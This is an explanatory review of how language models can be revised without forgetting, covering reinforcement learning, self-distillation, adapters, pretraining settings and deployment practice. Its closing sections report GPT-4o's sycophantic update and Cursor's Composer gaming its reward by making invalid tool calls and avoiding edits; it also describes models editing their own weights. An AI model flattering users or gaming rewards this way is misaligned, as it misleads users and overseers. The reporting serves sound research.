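Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model more than the task requires. A question often has many good answers, and the training data may contain one that the model would rarely give. Training then pushes the model towards that answer even if its usual answer was fine. On-policy training avoids this by using the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning, for example, strengthens the successful ones.

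In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written answers. They trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, using different settings, to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They then compared how well the versions had kept their scores on six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

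They claim that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the original model and the new one, measured on the new task. These invented figures show how two methods can be equally accurate and still differ greatly on this measure:

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After copying written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first method | 60% | 74% | 1% |
| Correct, second method | 20% | 25% | 98% |
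| Wrong | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both revised models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning keeps roughly the original balance between the two correct methods. Training on the written answers nearly eliminates the first method, because those answers happen to use only the second.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a small image network that had to report whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Naming any even digit counted as correct for an even one, so many different sets of answers were perfect. The network had also learned to recognise clothes, and the team measured how much of that ability it lost. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The team also calculated the perfect set of answers closest to the network's original ones, and ordinary fine-tuning on that set caused even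 less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the answers the network ends up giving, and that other training methods can produce them too.

In the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which means a straight line would account for about 27%. In some of its comparisons, a larger KL divergence did not come with more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, especially since a developer can calculate it without any old data, but it isn't accurate enough to replace tests of the model's other abilities.

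Keeping an updated model close to the original works best when the model can already do part of the new task. If it correctly names a company's new chief executive only once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning will almost never find a correct answer to reward. Any successful correction also has to change the model's answers to that question a lot, because it must make an unlikely answer likely.

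### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation makes up for a lack of successful attempts by giving one copy of the model a hint. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start with a set of questions, each paired with an example of a good response. One copy, the teacher, receives the question and the example and is told to answer in its own way, while the other, the student, receives only the question.

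The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves too. By the end, the student can answer much as the teacher does without seeing an example.

In a test of calling software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when it saw examples. The perfect score is unsurprising because each example answered the question being asked. More importantly, the model that saw the examples, which served as the teacher, had a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. A student trained by this teacher could therefore learn the task while changing less from the original model.

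The team also trained one model on three skills in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each new skill while keeping the earlier ones and its unrelated abilities. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. Self-distillation also worked better for teaching facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025.

Self-distillation may also help a model work out the consequences of a new fact. Cohen and colleagues found that a LLaMA model did this much better when the fact was in its prompt than when they had edited its weights. Self-distillation could train the model to give those better answers without the fact in its prompt, though the developer would have to choose questions about those consequences.

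The method depends on a model's ability to use an example in its prompt. Large-scale pretraining gives language models that ability, so in this case it makes later revision easier.

### How adapters limit a change

A common type of adapter, called LoRA, leaves each original matrix of weights W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + BAx

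If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter uses a 16-by-4,096 matrix A and a 4,096-by-16 matrix B, which together contain 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the number in W. The adapter can change W in at most 16 directions.

Having few weights to train does not guarantee that a model forgets little. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a LoRA adapter on a model with 205 million weights learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning did, and the model forgot more. Ganguli trained GPT-2 Medium on six kinds of text in turn, with 1 billion tokens of each: prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical research, Chinese and JavaScript. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on the earlier kinds as the model learned the later ones:

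| Method | Average rise in perplexity on earlier text | Fall in perplexity on Python when learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 54% | 75% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 39% | 70% |
| TFGN | 14% | 32% |

The adapter reduced the damage somewhat but did not come close to preventing it. TFGN, Ganguli's own addition to the model's architecture, preserved much more but also learned much less. Ganguli has not published how it works, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

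### Removing and stacking adapters

The clearest advantage of an adapter is that a developer can remove it and restore the model's original behaviour exactly. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) explains why this works. Training the adapter never changes the original weights W, so deleting its update BA leaves the model's original calculation. If training changes W directly, the new weights do not contain enough information to recover the old ones, and the developer needs a saved copy.

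Most developers can easily keep a copy of a model's old weights, since a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. But restoring that copy also undoes every later update. With separate adapters, a developer can withdraw a faulty revision from March and keep the one from April, provided that the April adapter does not depend on the March one. Removing an adapter only restores the model's earlier behavior, including any mistakes the adapter had corrected.

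Adapters can interfere with each other when several are used at once. Suppose two developers separately train adapters to raise the same output from 0 to 1. Each adapter works on its own, but together they raise the output to 2. Adapters for different subjects can interfere in the same way, because each one changes the calculation for every input. Training them together avoids this, but then they are no longer independent revisions that a developer can remove one at a time.

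The alternative is to switch on only the adapter that a request needs. That prevents interference, but the system must then choose the right adapter, and a question that involves two subjects may need two adapters. Chen and colleagues note that keeping new learning separate protects old abilities but can also stop one subject from helping with another. Storage also grows with each adapter, and 128 adapters of rank 16 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contain as many weights as the matrix itself.

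### Changing only the relevant memories

Sparse memory fine-tuning adds new knowledge to a model by changing a small share of the vectors in its memory layers. It works only on models that have these layers, which store a large number of vectors and look up only a few for each token. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta proposed changing only the vectors that the model looks up unusually often for the new text compared with pretraining text. Vectors that the model needs for all kinds of text stay fixed, even if it also looks them up for the new text.

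"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compares three ways of teaching a model new facts. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions by 89%, LoRA by 71% and sparse memory fine-tuning by only 11%. Because the model learned the new facts equally well each time, this is one of the clearest results in favor of limiting which weights change. However, the model was fairly small, and sparse memory fine-tuning requires memory layers, which most released models lack.

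The method selects entries by subject, so it may still miss other entries that follow from an old fact. Knowledge editing also makes narrow changes that usually don't carry over to related facts.

### Tokens that the new text never uses

Much of a model's forgetting can come from weights that have nothing to do with the new subject. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze one group of weights at a time while models learned Korean. In five of their six settings, freezing the little-used parts of the output layer removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting. The models learned Korean just as well.

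The output layer has a row of weights for each token. When a model trains on Korean text, most English tokens are never the right answer, so every correction lowers their scores slightly. These corrections are tiny, but they keep pointing in much the same direction. The training algorithm Adam then makes them much larger, because it divides each correction by its typical size. In simplified form, a steady correction g moves a weight by

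η × g / (g + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If g is only 10⁻⁶, the weight still moves by 99% of η. Han and colleagues raised ε for the output layer alone. At 10⁻⁴, the same weight moves by 1% of η, while one with a correction of 10⁻³ still moves by 91%. Tokens that appear in the new text can therefore keep learning while the others stay almost still.

In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, this change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming what the models learned. It did not help in the eighth, where the smallest model had collapsed during training. For one Qwen model learning Korean, combining the change with replay removed about 80% of the forgetting.

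A developer can estimate the risk in advance by counting how often the tokens needed for old text appear in the new text. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, loss rose by an average of 0.04 after training on mathematics and 0.66 after training on Korean, which shares far fewer tokens with the old text. But the explanation accounts for only part of the forgetting. When models learned to follow instructions in English, most of the forgetting came from elsewhere in the network, and the change removed only 6% to 15% of it.

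The developer also has to act during training, because putting the output weights back afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. This does not contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that restoring an old output layer helped a model learn again, since they tested how well the model learned new subjects, not whether it recovered old ones.

### Models with several speeds of learning

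The methods so far start with a model designed to be frozen. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Hope, an architecture based on this idea, adds blocks of weights that keep changing after release, but more slowly than the context window.

Over a million tokens, a block that updates every 100 tokens changes 10,000 times, while one that updates every 10,000 tokens changes 100 times. The fast block can absorb recent material, and the slow one changes less when something unusual appears. Having both resembles the overlapping memory systems of animals, which Lampinen thinks cumulative learning may need.

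In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope predicted text better than comparable standard models and was better at finding details in long inputs. These results show that the architecture can work as a language model, but they are much weaker evidence that it would keep its general abilities through months of updates. Showing that would require testing it on old material after a long period of updates on other material.

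### Weight edits that a model writes itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edit itself without any training. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems and wrote code to inspect and change its weights. It could compare the original and edited versions on the same problems. Before submitting an edit, it saw the result of a final test on 256 problems it could not otherwise use, and could still withdraw.

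The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. It added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a particular type, which makes those layers' record of earlier text fade faster. The original model often reached the right answer and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. After the edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. The edit seems mainly to have helped the model finish its answers, and there is no sign that the model learned any new mathematics.

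All eight sessions started from the original weights, and each edit the model submitted replaced the previous one, so the sessions were not a series of updates to one model. The model withdrew in five sessions. Fan and colleagues tested the best edit only on mathematics, so they could have missed a loss in another subject.

The researchers also overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model, which then solved none of 200 problems. The model located the damage and repaired enough of it for the copy to solve 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged version. It had tested the repair only on text, but the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems also rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% before the damage. This shows that a small edit can affect a wide range of abilities, and this one helped because it reversed a single fault. When a smaller model with 9 billion weights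 edited itself, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested edits that build on one another. In each of five rounds, a 27-billion-parameter model proposed eight edits, and the system kept the best one if it improved accuracy on 500 mathematics problems hidden from the model. The system merged each edit it kept into the weights, and the updated model proposed the next round's edits.

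Four rounds produced an edit worth keeping. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on the problems used to choose the edits, but by only 1.45 points on 500 separate problems. Part of the larger gain probably came from choosing edits that happened to suit the first set. The experiment still shows that a model can edit itself for a few rounds without losing ability, at least in mathematics.

### How far the tests go

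The methods have passed very different tests:

| Method | Successive updates | Weights in the largest main test | What researchers checked for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in TiC-LM | More than 100 | 3 billion | Web text from different periods and some specialised subjects |
| *Replay on Demand* | 1 | 12 billion | General text and four groups of abilities |
| Self-generated replay | 1, or 4 in a tiny model | 1 billion | Three benchmarks |
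| Reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* | 1 | 3 billion for language | Six benchmarks |
| Self-distillation | 3 | 7 billion | Earlier skills and unrelated abilities |
| LoRA in Ganguli's comparison | 6 | About 0.4 billion | Earlier kinds of text and everyday reasoning |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1 | 1.3 billion | Mainly general-knowledge questions |
| Higher ε in the output layer | 1 | 12 billion | Other kinds of text |
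| Hope | Continuous by design | 1.3 billion | Mainly language modelling and long inputs |
| Self-editing by Zhang and Li | 4 | 27 billion | New mathematics problems |

Replay has the best record over many updates, and it is the safest choice for a developer who has suitable old data. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning and self-distillation can teach a model a skill while preserving unrelated ones, but it comes from far fewer updates. The largest models in the table are those that edited themselves, and they were tested the most narrowly. None of these experiments tests a large model for a broad range of lost abilities after hundreds of updates, and a developer would need that evidence before letting a deployed model learn every day.

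The figures in circulation for closed commercial models are not reliable. The figures Ganguli quotes for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and others come from an earlier version of Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*. The current version has different models and different numbers. It describes one training procedure for all its models but treats the weights of the closed ones as inaccessible, and it describes the learning rate as both constant and falling.

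Developers can combine several of these methods because they address different parts of the problem. For example, they could generate training answers by self-distillation, train an adapter on those answers, and use replay to preserve the model's other abilities. But on nearly all the tests, a model scores well by keeping its old answers, so a good score does not show that it has given up beliefs it should no longer hold.

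## Can pretraining be changed so that models stay revisable?

Developers usually choose pretraining settings by how well the finished base model predicts text it has not seen. Springer and colleagues' results on OLMo-1B suggest that the best base model by this measure is sometimes not the easiest to revise. Part of the difficulty of revising models may therefore come from choosing these settings only to reduce pretraining loss. Several teams have tested this by changing one pretraining setting and comparing the resulting models before and after fine-tuning.

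### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Most language model developers train with AdamW, a version of Adam, in which each step replaces a weight w with

w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as w increases. Recent gradients have a running average m, and their squares have a running average v. As in Adam, dividing by √v enlarges small but steady corrections. The last term is the decay, and λ sets its strength.

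With the usual λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0004, the last term removes 0.004% of a weight per step. A weight that the gradients no longer support therefore takes about 17,000 steps to shrink by half, or about 1,700 with λ = 1.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of λ. The researchers then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks: six that require step-by-step reasoning, five on language and common sense, and one on refusing harmful requests. The best value for reasoning after fine-tuning was usually higher than the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss:

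| Model design | Tokens per weight | λ with the lowest pretraining loss | λ with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the 4-billion-weight model, the team tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the two best values might differ on a finer scale.

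The clearest reversal came with longer training. At 140 tokens per weight, the pretraining loss was 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with λ = 0.3 and 2.706 with λ = 1.0. The models trained with the two higher values predicted text less well, but both did noticeably better than the λ = 0.1 model after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

How much general ability a model loses depends on how strong the weight decay is. At 140 tokens per weight, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 61% to 60% before fine-tuning, and raising it to 1.0 lowered accuracy to 56%. At 20 tokens per weight, stronger decay did not lower accuracy on these benchmarks. Models that learned more from fine-tuning sometimes also lost more of their earlier accuracy.

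The team fine-tuned 216 versions of the OLMo 2 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and decay strengths, and those pretrained with stronger weight decay learned better. Testing more than one learning rate mattered because stronger decay also leaves a model with smaller weights, so a fine-tuning step of a given size changes them proportionally more. With only one rate, that might have explained the result.

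The researchers propose three other explanations. With stronger decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal state, so fine-tuning might have less new structure to build. Decay also simplified the matrices that determine where attention goes. At λ = 1, one of them used about half as many independent directions. Finally, the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text shrank, which suggests that the model had memorised less. Because the team varied only the decay, the experiment shows that decay improves fine-tuning, but it can't show which of these changes is responsible, since they all happened together.

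The best λ for later reasoning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training went from 20 to 140 tokens per weight. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, so the best value for such a model could be close to the usual 0.1. The researchers suggest that for very large or heavily trained models, a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than the added plasticity.

### Keeping the learning rate high

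Training at a constant learning rate also produced better fine-tuned models at much higher token counts. Yano and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, a ratio of tokens to weights close to Llama 3 8B's. The model with a constant rate scored 1.5 points below the best model with a falling rate before fine-tuning, but 0.7 points above it afterwards. When they added another 500 billion tokens of more specialised training, still at a constant rate, the model was 0.3 points behind before fine-tuning and 1.4 points ahead afterwards.

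Lowering the learning rate late in training can also undo the benefit. Of the 8-billion-weight models tested, the one that scored best before fine-tuning had trained at a constant rate, then at a falling rate during the specialised stage. After fine-tuning, it scored 2.5 points below the model whose rate never fell.

The models with falling learning rates ended in regions of the loss with two to three times the average curvature. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, those with higher curvature tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but this is based on only a few models.

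Developers might make models easier to revise by saving a copy just before they lower the learning rate. This would take little extra work for the many developers who already hold the rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only at the end. They could use the finished model for immediate work and start later revisions from the saved copy. That copy would lack anything the model learned afterwards, including its post-training, so developers would have to repeat those stages.

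### Training for a flatter valley

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims for low curvature directly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Suppose one valley has a minimum loss of 2.80 and a curvature of 40, while another has a minimum loss of 2.90 and a curvature of 10. Ordinary training favours the first because its minimum is lower. At 0.1 from each minimum, the losses are 3.00 and 2.95, so SAM favours the second.

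Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to pretrain a model with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens. After this model and a standard one had learned code equally well, loss on web text had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the standard one. But SAM calculates two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Using it only during the last tenth of pretraining, while the learning rate was falling, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% more computation.

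They tested the version that needs less compute on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens with the standard method. They trained one copy on 50 billion more tokens with SAM and another on the same tokens with the standard method. After fine-tuning, the SAM copy had lost 31% less of its general ability on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of varied instructions. Before fine-tuning, its average benchmark score was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2.

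This is some of the best evidence that long pretraining does not have to make models fragile. The standard copy had trained on just as many tokens, and SAM added only about 1% to the computing used in the original run. Watts and colleagues also did not need to know which tasks would come later. But about two thirds or more of the forgetting remained. Fine-tuning on text about music showed no improvement, although it had shown some of the largest gains in the small models, so a developer could not count on SAM to help with a particular revision.

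Two simpler changes also reduced forgetting in the 60-million-weight models. One was raising the peak learning rate, even above the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The other was shortening the period at the end of training when the learning rate declines. A decline over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but a decline over the last 5%, the shortest the team tried, gave the best balance between learning code and keeping old abilities.

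Versions of SAM that need less computation may make it practical to use for longer. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) reuse the gradient from the previous step, which avoids almost all of the computation SAM adds. They have tested this only on small language models such as Pythia-70M.

### Matching the training algorithm

Pretraining also affects which revision method works best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained a small GPT-2 model with either AdamW or Muon, a newer algorithm that spreads each update more evenly across directions. They then fine-tuned each version with each algorithm on mathematics, code and instructions. For a given amount of learning, each version forgot less when fine-tuned with the algorithm used to pretrain it.

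They found the same with Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained with AdamW. Fine-tuning all its weights on mathematics with AdamW gave a better balance than using Muon or a LoRA adapter. They have not tested a Muon-pretrained model of that size.

Muon produced a base model with a lower pretraining loss than AdamW did (2.974 compared with 3.010). But when Liu and colleagues used each algorithm for both pretraining and fine-tuning, Muon's advantage disappeared on mathematics. An experiment with artificial text suggests that models trained with Muon memorise examples more readily and may be slower to find a pattern when there are few examples. A developer who expects to revise a model on small datasets therefore has reason to compare algorithms after fine-tuning, and anyone revising someone else's model has reason to find out which algorithm was used to train it.

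### Practising a change in advance

Another approach is to put a model through the same kind of change repeatedly during pretraining. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) pretrained RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in missing words, on English text and replaced its token embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 updates. They did not reset the other weights, which had to keep working with newly learned embeddings. Continual backpropagation also resets parts of a network, but it selects little-used units instead of resetting a whole layer on a schedule.

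The researchers added a language by training new embeddings on only 5 million tokens while the rest of the network stayed frozen. They separately trained the rest of the network to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, then combined the two parts. Average accuracy across 14 new languages was 62.7% with resets and 53.3% without, where guessing would score about 33%.

The benefit varied greatly by language. Accuracy in Thai rose from 35.3% to 59.7%, while in Vietnamese it fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The resets also helped the model adapt faster. After 5,000 updates on the new languages, it averaged 57.8%, while the standard model averaged 37.2%, still close to guessing. The resets lowered accuracy in English from 86.1% to 85.1%.

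These resets prepare a model to learn a new vocabulary, but learning a new fact about a company or a law usually doesn't require one. The advantage also depends on having little data, since standard models adapted well when they had plenty. Chen and colleagues did not test models that generate text from left to right, as today's assistants do. Extending the idea to other revisions would mean deciding which parts of a model to disturb during pretraining. Disturbing weights that store facts could reduce accuracy by much more than one point.

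### Early data and later learning

The order of the training data might also affect how easily a model learns later. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "primacy bias" for cases where early data does lasting harm to how well a model learns later data.

One group of small image networks first trained on pictures with random labels, while a comparison group started with correct labels. Both groups then had the same second stage of 120,000 updates, mostly on correctly labelled pictures, with a quarter of the updates using a new set of random labels. Among the smallest networks, those that started with random labels never caught up with the comparison group, but the gap was much smaller in wider networks and almost disappeared in the largest.

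The harm remained even though the small networks could no longer reproduce most of the early random labels. In wider networks, the units most active on the early task generally overlapped less with those most active on the later one. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a large network can learn the new task with other units, while a small one has to reuse units that have become hard to change.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, using more data for the larger models. The first half of training used code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half used 75% English and 25% the earlier material. At all three sizes, these models ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start.

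This comparison is much less convincing than the one with images. English made up 87.5% of the training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others, so the first group might have done better simply because it was trained on more English. Training was also very short. The largest model was trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, and the smallest on about 2.9 bytes per weight. After so little training, the models may still have had plenty to gain from more English, whatever they were trained on first.

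### Introducing later data early

Harwani and Zheng's remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. Each step has a 30% chance of replacing the planned batch with one from a fixed sample of about a tenth of the English data. This adds no training steps, and the sample also stays in the later training data.

Exposure Therapy lowered the loss on English at every size for models that began with other material. It also lowered their loss on a test split equally between English and the earlier material, so they improved on English without worsening overall performance. However, the method raised the share of English in training from 37.5% to about 56%, which would probably help on both tests even if timing did not matter.

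Commercial training usually starts with general text and adds specialised material later, so Harwani and Zheng also reversed their original order to match. Exposure Therapy still generally helped the later subject. When they removed all English from the second half of training in the 100-million-weight models, Exposure Therapy improved German and Finnish but made little difference to code and mathematics, which share more with ordinary English text. Overall loss still fell in all four cases, partly because the models forgot less English.

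The larger obstacle for revision is that Exposure Therapy requires a sample of the later data. A developer planning a sequence of training stages has one, but a developer about to release a model cannot sample next year's news or future laws. Including many languages and subjects early might still prepare a model for some unfamiliar material, but these experiments always used examples from the later data itself.

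The method suits organisations that know what they will need. DatologyAI, a training-data company, tested the method in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It pretrained 1-billion-weight models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a set of 300 million tokens on chemistry, music or mathematical proofs, and then fine-tuned them on the same set. These models had a 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on the subject than models trained on the set only during fine-tuning, and they kept more of their general knowledge. Adding the subject data early barely changed general loss at the end of pretraining.

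On mathematical proofs, the 1-billion-weight model with early exposure beat an ordinary model three times its size. The main drawback is that the organisation has to pretrain its own model instead of fine-tuning an existing one. DatologyAI estimates that the savings from running a smaller model would cover the cost of pretraining after about a trillion tokens of use. Pretraining a new model would be far too expensive for most single revisions.

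### Protecting what a model already does

Developers know much more about the abilities they want a model to keep than about what it will later have to learn. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing post-training data into pretraining helps a model keep what it learns from that data through later training. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion weights in three stages. In one version, they trained a model on general web text, then music, then chemistry, and measured how much it still knew about music at the end.

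When the second stage continued until the 135-million-weight models stopped improving, adding the music data to pretraining made almost no difference to how well they knew music immediately afterward. But the models pretrained with that data forgot less about music while learning chemistry, so a test before release would not have shown the benefit.

Feng and colleagues also separated the timing of data from its quantity, which Harwani and Zheng did not do. They gave every model exactly one pass through the music data and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Models that saw more of it during pretraining were worse at music after the second stage but better at it after learning chemistry, so timing affects how long an ability lasts. But a dedicated later stage worked best for initial learning, which is hard to reconcile with a strong primacy bias. Dividing the data between the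 two stages gave the best balance of initial learning and retention.

A developer could use early exposure to protect safety training from the later updates that Ji and colleagues found could weaken it, without needing to know what those updates will be. But early exposure might also protect things that later turn out to be wrong. "The Finetuner's Fallacy" cites earlier research in which unsafe behaviour learned during pretraining was harder to remove afterwards. Early exposure therefore suits abilities that should last, such as following instructions, better than facts that are likely to change. Filtering the pretraining data is still the safer choice for knowledge that a developer never wants in the model.

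### Tests at larger scale

Yano and colleagues pretrained the largest models in these studies, with 8 billion weights. The weight decay experiments used models of up to 4 billion weights, and those on SAM and early exposure used models of up to about 1 billion. Leading developers may have tried similar changes privately, but published results do not show whether the benefits hold for their largest models.

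Some of the changes would take little extra compute to try. Stronger weight decay and a constant learning rate add none, and SAM can start from a model that has already finished pretraining. But a full comparison at the largest scale would require two expensive pretraining runs. A developer could instead split a single run into two copies near the end, as Watts and colleagues did, and compare them after making the same revisions to each.

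Such a comparison would also need to cover more than one revision. These experiments mostly fine-tune a model once, though Feng and colleagues do so twice, and measure what it learned and what it kept. None tests whether a model gives up an old belief more readily. A flatter valley might make that harder, because it makes the model's existing predictions less sensitive to changes in the weights.

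## How are deployed systems revised today?

Developers mostly revise a deployed model by replacing it with a newer one. Between replacements they change the text the model receives, which they can do within hours and undo just as quickly. At least one company also updates its model's weights several times a day based on what its users do.

### New models and new text

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer collects feedback on a released model, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that the version in use learns nothing from its users, even when they tell it that it did a good job.

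The release cycle has become fairly short. An informal count, *Plotting AI model release cadence*, lists 13 major models from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, or about one every three to four months from each company. It lists eight from Google, seven from Meta and five from DeepSeek. Frequent releases limit how long a mistake lasts, but a release may come from a new pretraining run, which replaces the old model instead of revising it.

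Developers can revise a deployed system by changing its system prompt, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of two other models. They can also give the model stored notes. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, memory features in Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of each new conversation. Programmers keep files of instructions that a coding agent loads in every session. When a long task fills the context window, the software condenses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens.

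A wrong note can mislead the model in every later session. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) therefore proposes that the program that manages the notes check each one before saving it, using tools with read-only access to the company's systems.

### Withdrawing an update

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI used these options in an emergency when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had released the update on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

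In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The usual tests had looked good, and users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

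The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old weights. It undid the whole update, including any improvements, rather than correcting the fault. It was also possible only because people noticed the fault within days. If a fault took six months to appear, a developer might have to give up several later updates as well.

### New weights every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, described a much faster cycle in March 2026. The company can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

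In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of its model and converts users' reactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the updated model through a set of tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if no score has fallen significantly. The short cycle keeps training fully or nearly on-policy. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions, which limits the method to products with many users.

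In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how many updates produced them. But a five-hour cycle allows up to 144 updates in 30 days, while most published experiments on large models stop after a few. Cursor's practice is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep updating a useful model at this pace, but weaker evidence that the model keeps its general abilities. The published measures cover only programming, and a model could lose much of its knowledge of history or French and still be a useful programming tool.

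Cursor does not need to pretrain its own models. Its Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*. Cursor then trained it further with reinforcement learning, so Moonshot's pretraining did not prevent Cursor from changing the model substantially.

The main difficulty Jackson and colleagues describe is reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers want. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. This probably happened because training made ordinary failed attempts less likely but did not affect invalid calls, so invalid calls became relatively more common. Cursor fixed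 the problem by counting them as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall sharply, and it changed the reward to correct this.

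Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool real users than to game a simulated test, because real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, where users can tell whether it works, but less so for conversation, since the users who tried OpenAI's flattering update seemed to like it.

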